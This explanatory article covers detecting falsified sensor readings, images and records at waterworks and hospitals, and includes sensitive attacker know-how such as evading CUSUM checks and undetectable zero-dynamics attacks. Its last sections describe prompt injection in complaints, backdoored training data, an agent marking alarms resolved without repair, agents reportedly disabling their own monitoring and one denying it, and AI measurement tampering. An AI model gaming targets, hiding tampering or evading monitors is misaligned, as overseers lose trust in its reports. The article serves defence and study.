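Attackers don't need an AI model for this calculation, though one could help them work out H from stolen project files.

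### Choosing which meters to secure

If the attacker can't alter one of the meters required for a false data injection, the false readings no longer agree and the residual returns. Which meter to protect depends on which quantity the official needs to know.

| Secured meter | What the attacker can no longer falsify unnoticed | What the attacker can still falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Meter 1 | Flow to the east | Flow to the west, and so the total |
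| Meter 2 | Flow to the west | Flow to the east, and so the total |
| Meter 3 | Total flow | How the total divides between east and west |

Suppose the town's hospital is in the east, and an official must decide whether it is getting enough water. Securing meter 1 is sufficient for that decision. The attacker can still add 10 to meters 2 and 3 without causing a residual, but the estimate for the east stays correct.

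The waterworks has to secure more meters to protect every quantity. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that it is necessary and sufficient to secure a set of "basic measurements", which are just enough readings to work out all the unknown quantities without the others. Any two of the town's three meters would do, but a grid with 300 unknown quantities would need 300 secured meters. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) therefore looks for the cheapest set that protects only the quantities an operator chooses. A list of what each decision depends on would help the operator choose those quantities.

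Someone who can open a meter's cabinet or reprogram its controller can falsify a reading before the meter encrypts it, so encrypting the messages isn't enough to secure the meter.

### Slow changes

Checks on a single moment miss changes that are small but persistent. A tank gives engineers more to work with, because each depth should follow from the one before:

next depth = last depth + (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area

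In a tank with a floor area of 100 square metres, one extra cubic metre of water raises the depth by 1 centimetre. The software can predict the depth this way every minute and compare it with the sensor's reading.

Suppose the residual is normally about 0.8 millimetres in size, and a slow attack raises the average to 1.2. An alarm set at 3 millimetres might never go off. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses instead. After each reading, the software calculates

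C = max(0, previous C + t − b)

where *t* is the size of the latest residual and *b* is an allowance for normal error. With an allowance of 1.0, the sum keeps falling back to zero in normal operation, since the average residual is below the allowance. During the attack it grows by 0.2 a minute on average. It therefore reaches an alarm threshold of 5 after about 25 minutes, or somewhat earlier or later because of random variation.

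An attacker who wants to get the largest false value past this test has to know the exact sum when the attack begins. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) counts this as an advantage over tests that look at each moment separately. A patient attacker can avoid detection without knowing the sum by keeping every residual below the allowance, so that the sum never grows.

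If the model starts each prediction from the last reported depth, an attacker can avoid detection by falsifying the depth gradually. Always reporting 0.9 millimetres more than the model predicts causes no alarm, and the reported depth drifts from the true one by 5.4 centimetres an hour. After about 43 hours, the display would show 3.1 metres when the true depth was 0.8 metres.

The waterworks can make a second prediction that starts from the last depth a technician checked by eye. The gap would then be 5.4 centimetres after an hour and keep growing. But errors in this prediction also build up, so someone still has to look into the tank regularly. If one flow meter reads 1% too high at 100 cubic metres an hour, the predicted depth will be wrong by 24 centimetres after a day.

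### Secret test signals

Replay attacks, which Stuxnet used, can get past these tests, as Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014) note in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy that researchers call physical watermarking. The controller makes small, secret, random changes to its own commands and checks whether the readings respond.

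At the waterworks, it could work like this:

1. Every ten seconds, the controller picks +1 or −1 at random and makes the pump run slightly faster or slower.
2. The true flow rises or falls by about 0.5 litres a second in response. Nobody could see this on a chart, because the flow also varies randomly by about 2 litres a second.
3. The software subtracts the flow it would have expected without the test signal, and multiplies what is left by that moment's +1 or −1.
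4. It averages the results over many readings.

If the readings are live, the average will be close to 0.5, because each response has the same sign as the change that caused it. Replayed readings contain the response to an earlier night's signal, which matches tonight's only by chance, so their average will be close to zero. After 400 readings, or 67 minutes, random variation in the average is only about 0.1, so software that raises an alarm whenever the average is below 0.25 would be wrong less than 1% of the time, whether the readings are live or replayed.

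The test signal slightly disturbs the process it protects and may add wear to pumps and valves. Doubling its size cuts the time needed for detection to a quarter, from 67 minutes to about 17, but disturbs the process more. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, by Liu, Yan and colleagues, treats the choice of signal as a trade-off between control performance and detection, and gives a procedure for plants whose exact behaviour is unknown. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) limit how often the controller adds the signal during normal operation, using two thresholds on a running estimate of the probability of an attack.

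Researchers have applied the idea to water systems as well, as in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* (2022).

The test signal has to stay secret. An attacker who has taken over the controller can read it and add the expected response to the false readings. Another attacker might succeed without knowing the signal, by taking the live readings and removing only the effects of the attack, which leaves the response to the test signal in place. This requires a good model of the plant, while replaying recorded readings does not.

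### Attacks that cannot cause an alarm

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows which attacks can escape each kind of check, assuming an attacker who knows everything about the system and has unlimited computing power. An attack is undetectable if some normal operating condition would produce exactly the same readings. Neither a simple threshold nor an AI model can tell the two situations apart from those readings alone.

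A static monitor, such as the three-meter check, compares readings from one moment. It can't detect any attack that changes only the physical process, because correct readings of a sabotaged process still agree with each other. A dynamic monitor also uses the way readings should change over time, as the tank model does. To fool it, the attack has to fit the system's physics at every moment. In mathematical terms, the attack signal, u, has to cause some disturbance, x, that satisfies two conditions:

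- Eẋ = Ax + Bu
- 0 = Cx + Du

Some systems can undergo disturbances that follow their laws of motion but add nothing to any sensor reading. Engineers call these disturbances zero dynamics. A dynamic monitor can't detect an attack that uses only zero dynamics.

Secret test signals don't help against these attacks. In a linear system, the readings are the sum of the response to the attack and the response to the test signal, so an attack that contributes nothing to the readings still contributes nothing when the controller adds a test signal. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay, which test signals do expose, is not the worst attack a defender could face. Mo and Sinopoli's method is still useful, since a real attacker may have recordings of the plant but no accurate model of it.

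One of their examples is a theft of water from a simulated town network with 119 pipes and 7 pressure sensors. The attacker:

- takes water from a reservoir
- falsifies the pressure reading at that reservoir
- adjusts a nearby pump so that the pressure in the rest of the network doesn't change.

The other six sensors give accurate readings that show nothing unusual. The attacker needs to know very little about the network beyond how the reservoir affects the pump. But a flow meter between the reservoir and the pump would reveal the theft unless the attacker falsified its readings too. Adding a sensor in the right place can therefore improve detection more than upgrading the software that reads the existing ones.

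A second example shows the value of securing even one meter. In a standard model of a power grid with 14 connection points, false readings from four meters can escape a static monitor. But when Pasqualetti and colleagues assumed that one measurement, the angle of a generator's rotor, was certainly correct, a dynamic monitor could detect false readings from any number of the other meters. The generator responds to the rest of the grid, so its movements over time contain enough information to reconstruct the state of the whole grid, and any false reading will conflict with that reconstruction.

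This result assumes an accurate model and no random measurement errors. In a real grid, an attacker could hide small changes within those errors, and a reconstruction from one meter might be too imprecise to use. The result is still a good reason to secure a meter whose readings respond to many parts of the system.

### Detectors that learn from past readings

Many plants have no accurate set of equations. Their engineers can instead train software on readings from normal operation and have it flag anything unusual. If someone was already falsifying readings during the training period, the software will treat the false readings as normal.

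Much of the research uses data from one small plant, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. The main dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks, with readings from 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes one attack that held the reported water level in a tank at 700 millimetres while a pump drew water out for 20 minutes.

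These studies commonly measure recall, the share of attacked moments that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged moments that were attacks. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) reports that one method reached a recall of 0.954 on SWaT but a precision of only 0.70, so three in ten of its flags were false. Principal component analysis, a much older statistical technique, reached a precision of 0.92 because many of the plant's sensors and actuators have simple linear relationships.

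Newer studies add language models. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on descriptions of messages sent over Modbus, the protocol that FrostyGoop used. Without further training, GPT-4o used written safety principles and a few examples to label each message "normal" or "critical". The study compared it with conventional detectors trained on the same data, including LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

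| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy | Recall for critical messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC | GPT-4o | 0.984 | 0.963 |
| CIC | LightGBM | 0.976 | 0.882 |
| LeMay | GPT-4o | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| LeMay | LightGBM | 0.999 | 1.000 |

GPT-4o caught more of the critical messages in the first dataset but raised many more false alarms than LightGBM in the second. Kong and colleagues say choosing between two labels is probably easier than the work of a real control room.

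For false sensor readings, the larger problem is that the descriptions GPT-4o received left out the measured value. Each one gave the message's direction, type, approximate length and timing, the device concerned and any error code. If an attacker sent a depth of 3.1 instead of 0.8 in an ordinary message at the usual time, the description would be the same. The method could catch a flood of messages or an unexpected command, but it doesn't check whether a reading is true.

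Cost would also limit its use. Kong and colleagues estimate $0.42 to $1.42 per thousand messages. On a network with 100 messages a second, checking all of them would cost roughly $3,600 to $12,300 a day.

Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, looked for attacks in the sensor values using a digital twin, a virtual copy of a plant that runs alongside it. Their twin replayed SWaT recordings in 30-second windows and calculated features such as how fast each reading was rising and whether it had frozen. Fixed rules then checked for four kinds of attack: a false tank level, a valve being forced open and shut, frozen sensors, and a slow drift. If no rule matched, the software passed the window to a language model, and further checks rejected physically impossible answers.

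Over a run of 1,400 steps, the system detected all four attacks within one window of their start and raised no false alarms. Isolation Forest, a common anomaly detector used for comparison, caught only the frozen sensors and wrongly flagged 273 windows, or 19.5% of the run.

We can learn little about the language model from these results. The researchers tried two, a small one on their own computer and a commercial one in the cloud, and got identical final results because the rules did most of the detecting. They had tuned those rules to SWaT and tested them on only these four attacks. Isolation Forest had no such rules, and it doesn't account for the order of readings or the connection between a pump and a water level. A fairer comparison would have tested both methods on attacks that the rules' designers had never seen.

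In *L2M-AID*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe an even more ambitious system, in which a team of AI agents detects attacks and responds to them. They report a detection rate of 97.2% and a more stable plant process than rival systems achieved. But they tested it on replayed recordings and on artificial attacks generated from a model of SWaT's normal behaviour. A recording doesn't change when an agent closes a valve, so it can't show whether closing the valve would have helped.

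### Why test scores can be too high

Some studies use a lenient scoring method called point adjustment. If a detector flags even one moment of an attack, the researchers count the whole attack as flagged. This can make a useless detector look excellent, though the method may seem reasonable because one alarm could be enough to alert staff.

Suppose every attack lasts ten minutes, and a detector flags 1% of all seconds completely at random. The chance that it flags at least one of an attack's 600 seconds is

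1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

About 12% of the readings in SWaT's test data come from attacks. With that share, the random detector would get the scores below, which include F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall.

| Scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each second separately | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| With point adjustment | 0.93 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

The random detector would appear to beat the methods in the 2021 survey.

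The effect is not always so large. *SRLR* (2025) gives scores with and without adjustment, and for one detector on a system that regulates a power grid's frequency, adjustment raised F1 only from 0.336 to 0.354. *PhaseNet++* (2026), another study that uses SWaT, doesn't adjust its scores. It also sets the alarm threshold by a simple rule fixed in advance, so the researchers can't choose a threshold after seeing which one catches the most attacks. A high score is hard to trust if the study doesn't explain how it counted detections.

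SWaT's tens of thousands of attacked readings provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 36 attacks on one plant over four days and readings a second apart are nearly identical. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) reports that 26 of the attacks changed a single point in a single stage and only 8 involved several points. The dataset therefore contains few of the coordinated attacks that Liu and colleagues described, in which false readings support each other.

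The test by Kampourakis and colleagues included only four attacks. Even if these had been a random sample of all possible attacks, a detector that catches 47% of attacks would have a 5% chance of catching all four. The uncertainty is greater than this because the researchers chose the attacks and wrote the rules to fit them.

A waterworks that is considering such a detector can first test it on several months of its own readings that the detector wasn't trained on, counting the alarms per week to see whether staff would have time to investigate each one. Staff could then falsify copies of those readings by changing one meter, adding a slow drift, replaying another night's readings, and changing several meters so that they still agree. The supplier shouldn't know in advance which changes they will make. If the detector misses the changes to several meters, staff should repeat that test, leaving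 a different meter unaltered each time, to find out which one would be most worth securing.

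## Checking images, recordings and documents

Officials can't check a picture, recording or scanned letter against a calculated value, the way a waterworks can check the reported water level in its tank. Instead, they can look for signs of manipulation in the file or trace it back to the device that made it.

Some false images come from outside the institution. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1197*, firefighters in Manila reportedly sent four fire trucks in response to what turned out to be an AI-generated photo of a burning truck. A photo from a stranger carries little authority, and the crews could check it by going to the scene.

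An attacker can also replace a file inside a system that staff trust. Radiologists assume that a scan in the hospital's archive shows the patient named on it, so they tend to trust a false scan stored there.

A fake can also come from outside an institution and end up in its records. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the Chinese outlet Dazhong News in which somebody submitted a photograph, edited to remove two parked vehicles, as proof that a fire hazard was gone. Once a clerk files such a photo, later readers will take it for part of the inspection record.

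### Altered medical scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested how well AI could falsify CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. They trained one model to add signs of lung cancer and another to remove them. The software automatically cut a small cube out of a scan, redrew its contents to fit the surrounding tissue, and pasted it back.

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience examined 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them another 20 scans, ten of which were altered.

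| | Diagnosed the added cancer as real | Missed the removed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 99% | 94% |
| After the warning | 60% | 87% |

Each figure after the warning is based on only 15 judgements. The paper also gives higher averages (70% and 90% after the warning), which seem to include a cancer-screening program that the attack also fooled. The warning led the radiologists to start calling some genuine scans false.

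AI made the fakes harder to detect. When the researchers pasted pictures of real tumours into healthy scans without AI, one of the radiologists recognised all ten fakes but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

In a separate test, a hospital let the researchers place a small device on its CT scanner's network connection. They intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the system had sent unencrypted. The supplier of the hospital's archive software told them that its customers don't turn on encryption. The standard file format for scans can hold a digital signature from the scanner, but the researchers had never seen a hospital archive use one.

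The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026. It tested whether radiologists and AI models could recognise X-rays generated by newer image models than those of 2019. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 images, half of them AI-generated. Before the radiologists knew the study's purpose, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and only seven had spotted the fakes. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), once they knew, they told real from fake about 75% of the time for images made with ChatGPT and 70% for chest X-rays from a specialised model; guessing would score 50%. More experienced radiologists did no better than junior ones. Four general AI models scored between 52% and 89%, depending on the model and the set of images.

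The fakes often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones and unusually clean fractures. They were also entirely invented images, so a hospital could expose many of them by comparing them with the patient's earlier X-rays. The tampering in *CT-GAN* is harder to catch this way because it leaves the rest of the patient's body unchanged. A new scan on a different machine would still show that a tumour had been added, but someone would have to think of ordering that scan.

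### Synthetic satellite images

In late July 2026, Google added AI-generated satellite images to its products, then paused the feature after journalists, human rights advocates and analysts objected (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*). NPR ran the story with an AI-generated image of fires on and near Kharg Island, an Iranian island in the Persian Gulf. Few people can visit such a place to check, so a false image of it may go uncorrected for longer than a fake photo of a burning truck in Manila.

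In March, a viral post claimed that somebody had painted aircraft silhouettes on the ground to trick an enemy into bombing them. The picture in the post was AI-generated, according to *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026) by Soar Atlas, which runs an online map service. Soar Atlas advises readers to be suspicious of an image with no named supplier or with more detail than commercial satellites normally capture.

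These signs reveal careless fakes, but anyone can blur a picture and add a supplier's name. An official should therefore give the named supplier the place and date and ask for its own copy. If an attacker had replaced the file in the supplier's archive, the supplier would unknowingly confirm the false picture, and only an image from another company's satellite would reveal the tampering.

### What detectors find

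Detection software looks for traces that AI models leave in a picture, such as unnatural patterns in the fine detail. It has to work on images from generators it wasn't trained on and on files that email or messaging programs have compressed.

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect AI-generated images. The organizers supplied training images from 20 generators and kept most of the best generators back for the tests. They also degraded half the test images with blur, compression and other changes. The scores below are the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine picture, so guessing would score 0.5.

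| Team | Undamaged images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Ninth place | 0.995 | 0.834 |

The two teams scored almost equally on clean images, so a supplier that quotes only clean scores leaves out the result that matters most to buyers. The winners had also trained on images from commercial generators related to some of those in the test, so the test generators were not entirely new to their detector.

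Compression alone can make detectors of AI-generated images much less accurate. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that heavy JPEG compression reduced one detector's accuracy from 91% to 75%. The researchers' own detector fell only from 93% to 90%.

Detectors do much worse on fakes that people have used to deceive or advertise. Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on WildAIGC-Bench, a collection of 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted. Ten specialised image detectors averaged 58%, when guessing would score 50%. One of them scored 61%, after averaging 95% on eight earlier collections. The best of the 24 systems was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general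 AI model, at 79%.

The general models did better partly because they used clues such as watermarks and knowledge of news events. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rejected a fake news photo of a train because it carried the watermark of an AI video generator, then accepted the same picture after the researchers cropped the watermark out. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. A chest scan or a photo of a fire exit has no watermark and shows no famous event that a model could check it against.

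Small edits were the hardest to find. Yu and colleagues had 20 edited photographs and their originals, and for 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 systems accepted both versions. In one pair, none of the systems could tell the photo with parked vehicles from the one without them.

Even the best system would produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Gemini caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the genuine photographs. At those rates, if a town filed 10,000 inspection photos a year and 20 were fake, Gemini would catch 12 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 160 genuine photos. Staff could use the flags to decide which photos to examine first, but a flag is weak grounds for accusing anyone, and the lack of one is weak evidence that a photo is genuine.

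The collection contains only fakes that had already been exposed, and undiscovered ones may be even harder to detect. All these tests used still pictures, so their scores can't be applied to audio, video or scanned letters.

### What a valid signature proves

Instead of looking for signs of falsification, an institution can ask the device to sign each file when it is made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose records are called Content Credentials. For a photograph, it works like this:

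1. The camera computes a hash of the picture and puts it in a record with other details, such as the time, the place and the device.
2. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate, issued by an authority on C2PA's list of trusted issuers, links the key to the signer.
3. A separate time-stamping service can confirm that the file existed at a certain moment.
4. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed record of each change and refers back to the earlier version.
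5. The reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature, the certificate and the time stamp.

Each check in the last step answers a narrow question.

| Check | What it shows if it passes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The picture hasn't changed since signing | Whether it was false before |
| Signature | The signer's key signed it | Whether someone stole the key or tricked the device |
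| Certificate | A recognised issuer vouched for the signer, and hasn't withdrawn the certificate | Whether the issuer has heard of a break-in |
| Time stamp | The file existed by then | How long before that the event took place |

If hospital scanners signed their scans and the viewing software checked the signatures, the network attack that Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated would fail. An intruder inside the scanner could still alter a scan before the scanner signed it.

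C2PA states that its credentials cannot establish whether content is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged accident, or of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. If somebody painted aircraft on a runway, a satellite image of them would be genuine, but an analyst could still mistake them for real aircraft.

The device can also be at fault. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, used a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera in September 2025 to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. This withdrew trust from genuine pictures as well as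 false ones. Some checking websites still accepted the false pictures, heise online's *Photo news* reports. An institution should therefore confirm that its software checks for revoked certificates.

A missing signature is weak evidence of tampering, because most files have never had one and social media sites often strip it out when they resize a picture. C2PA's partial remedy is to store a copy of the record elsewhere and find it again through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's content. Fingerprints can match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

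### Documents and recordings

Signed PDF files have used the same kind of certificate since 2000 (C2PA, 2025), so many institutions can already check signed documents. If the town's laboratory signs its reports, the official can confirm that the bacteria result is the one the laboratory issued, but the signature doesn't show that the sample came from the right tap.

If a clerk prints a signed report and scans it, the scan loses this protection because it does not carry the laboratory's signature. Signing the scan would only show that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Staff should keep the original file, with a time stamp and proof that the certificate was valid when the laboratory signed. Someone may need to check the report in ten years, after the certificate has expired.

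Recordings can mislead without any manipulation. If an intruder shows guards last Tuesday's footage of an empty corridor, the video is real, so there is no trace of AI for a detector to find. Guards can test for this by switching a light in the corridor on and off and watching whether the picture changes, much as engineers test for replayed sensor readings. An official who receives a recorded phone instruction can call the supposed speaker back on a number already on file, which works even when the voice is a perfect imitation.

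### Checking one doubtful picture

Suppose a contractor emails a waterworks a photo showing that a broken tank hatch is now closed and locked. An official there doesn't quite trust the photo, and an open hatch could let in animals or an intruder.

1. **Get the original.** Staff keep the emailed file unchanged and ask for the one on the phone or camera that took it, using contact details they already had. For a satellite picture they would go to the supplier, and for a medical scan to the scanner's own storage. If the contractor can't produce an original, they note that and continue.
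2. **Check the signature and the time.** They verify the signature with up-to-date software and compare the time stamp with the date of the repair. A time stamp from after the repair doesn't rule out a photo taken before the hatch broke. If there is no signature, the date in the file is only a claim, since anyone can edit it.
3. **Compare it with another view of the same place.** An old inspection photo can confirm that this is the right tank, but only a recent view can show whether the hatch is closed now. A second photo from the contractor would add little, because the same person could falsify both. A technician with a ladder would settle it.
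4. **Record what remains unverified.** The entry might read: "Original received from contractor's phone. Signature valid, time stamp 3 December, 14:10. Hatch matches 2024 inspection photo. Nobody from the waterworks has seen the lock." The last sentence should stay with the picture when somebody copies it into a report.

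## Checking AI systems that write or summarise records

The note that nobody has seen the lock is useful only while it stays with the photo. If an AI system writes the waterworks' Monday report, it may shorten the entry to "hatch repaired". The photo, the signature and the note are still correct in the file, but the official reads a claim that nobody has checked.

An AI system that can write to the database might also delete correct readings, such as Saturday's 0.8 metres. One that filters alarms might hide the low-water alarm while the tank is still emptying. One that writes the summary can mislead the official even if every record is correct, and could misstate the town's tank level, chlorine reading and laboratory result all at once.

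Software can also miss problems because it is too slow. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, point out that defective products may pass uninspected if an image-checking model works more slowly than the production line. An alarm filter could fall behind in the same way when hundreds of alarms arrive at once. The waterworks could send staff any alarm that the filter hasn't processed within ten seconds, and keep alarms that protect lives out of the filter.

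A false summary can come from an ordinary error, hostile text in the records, corrupted training data, or a model that misreports because doing so serves its goal. These causes have different remedies, but the summary may read the same in all four cases.

### Ordinary errors

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The company calls this the hallucination rate:

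wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. In October 2026, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. For four other models, the published scores imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

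| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Fable gives the most correct answers, but Argon gives the fewest wrong ones. Argon may therefore be the better choice for summaries in which a missing reading has to stay missing.

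These rates don't predict how many sentences in a summary will be false. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics and tested what models can recall, but a system that summarises the tank's readings is given those readings. The rates are more relevant when readings are missing. If the sensor was offline for three hours on Saturday night, a model that tends to guess might write that the depth "remained stable".

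The rate can also change a lot between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but two months later it had risen to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Settings matter too, since Gemini 4 Carbon scored 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium. An institution should therefore repeat its own tests whenever the supplier updates the model or staff change its settings.

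A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol lost 14 points on a software question-and-answer test because it was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts. A hallucination rate wouldn't measure these omissions, because an omitted fact isn't a wrong answer.

Tests that supply the source documents are closer to an institution's work. Artificial Analysis runs one such test on legal tasks. Judges compare each piece of work with its source documents, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A waterworks could mark its own trial summaries this way, and also give no credit to a summary with a serious omission.

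### Hostile text in the records

Prompt injection means putting text where an AI system will read it, so that the system treats it as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it is summarising as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. For example, someone might send a town a complaint that includes an instruction to the software summarising complaints, and the summary might then report no complaints from the east side.

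Without a password, anyone who can fill in a web form or email an invoice can submit text that the model will read. Every record stays exactly as the institution received it, so hashes and ledger checks show no changes.

Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against commercial AI assistants since at least 2023, but none of the attacks described earlier is known to have used it to falsify a public record.

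Unlike the other three causes, prompt injection leaves evidence in the source material, so staff can look for passages addressed to software instead of to the institution. They should read both the page and the text the system extracted from each file, because a file can contain text that doesn't show on the page. If one record looks suspicious, they can remove it from a copy of the records and run the summary again. If the missing complaints reappear, that record is probably responsible, but staff should repeat the comparison several times because a model's output varies from run to run.

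### Corrupted training data

A model can also learn to produce false summaries before it sees any of the institution's current records. An attacker might plant examples in the training data that make the model behave normally until a particular name or phrase appears. Researchers call this a backdoor. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) calls further training on trusted data a "classic and effective" defence.

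The damage may occur without an attacker. If the waterworks trains a model on five years of its own Monday reports, and the staff who wrote them usually left out brief drops at night, the model will probably leave out such drops too. Removing a suspicious record and running the summary again won't help, because nothing is wrong with the current records.

An institution that buys a model can seldom inspect the supplier's training data, but it can control the data it adds. It should keep a dated copy of that data, record who contributed each part, and, before training on old reports, compare a sample of them with the raw readings.

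### Misreporting in pursuit of a goal

Suppose a waterworks instructs an AI agent to keep the number of unresolved alarms below five. The agent can meet this target by getting the faults repaired or by marking alarms as resolved without any repair, and an official who sees only the count can't tell which it did.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one later denied doing so. OpenAI did not consider these incidents its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). They happened during coding work at an AI company, so they can't be used to estimate how often a system that writes summaries would misreport. But an institution shouldn't accept an agent's own account of its work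 as the only evidence.

Staff can check whether most of the errors favour the same side. Random errors should make the waterworks look worse about as often as better. If 19 of 20 errors make it look better, chance alone is a very unlikely explanation, since the probability of at least 19 random errors out of 20 doing so is about 1 in 50,000. The pattern doesn't prove that the model was pursuing a goal, because it might have learned the habit from overly favourable old reports.

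### The diamond and the camera

Researchers call it measurement tampering when an AI system alters several measurements so that they indicate a good result it hasn't achieved. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a thought experiment in which an AI system operates the defences of a vault containing a diamond, and people watch through a camera.

1. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions.
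2. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve.
3. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. In one of them, the diamond disappears but the camera goes on showing it.

The video from that plan looks just as good as a video of a diamond that is still there, so the system may choose that plan.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might defeat them all. They also think it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

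Their alternative is to train a second part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using simple cases in which people already know the answer. This could work because the model must take the tampering into account somewhere in its calculations to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the diamond has gone.

That training would reward two different kinds of reporter equally. One gives the answer that follows from the model's calculations, and the other gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is the only time anyone needs the reporter. If people make mistakes in the training examples, the second reporter will score higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

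The same thing could happen at the waterworks. If staff rate each draft summary by comparing it with the operator display, a system that repeats the display will earn the same ratings as one that works out the true depth, as long as the display is correct. When the display is false, the system that repeats it will earn higher ratings.

### Redwood Research's tests

In 2023, Roger and his colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created four sets of test cases for this problem. Each case has several measurements and a true answer. The measurements always match the true answer in trusted cases, but in untrusted cases they may all be positive when the true answer is no. Researchers could train detection methods on the text and measurements from both groups, but not on the true answers for the untrusted cases.

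| Test cases | Example of a false all-clear | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated vault, with checks on shine, hardness and a printed description | A rock as hard as the diamond has replaced it, and someone has altered the other two checks | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target and an auditor | The AI forges the bank's website and the transaction records | The best method beat the simple ones but was far from perfect |
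| Rules for rewriting a text | A different rule adds the features that the checks look for | Two methods beat the simple ones |
| Computer programs and their tests | A program that should add two numbers only doubles the first, and every test adds equal numbers | The simple methods did better than the new ones |

The score was the chance that a method would rate a randomly chosen genuine all-clear above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the stories, some of the simple methods did worse than guessing.

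The method that performed best on the stories was trained on failed deceptions, where the measurements contradicted each other, for instance when the bank's website showed the profit but a telephone call to the bank did not. It then looked for similar signs in cases where all the measurements agreed.

It is unclear how close the methods came to the best possible score on the vault. According to the paper's text, they all fell well short of a model trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table, four came close.

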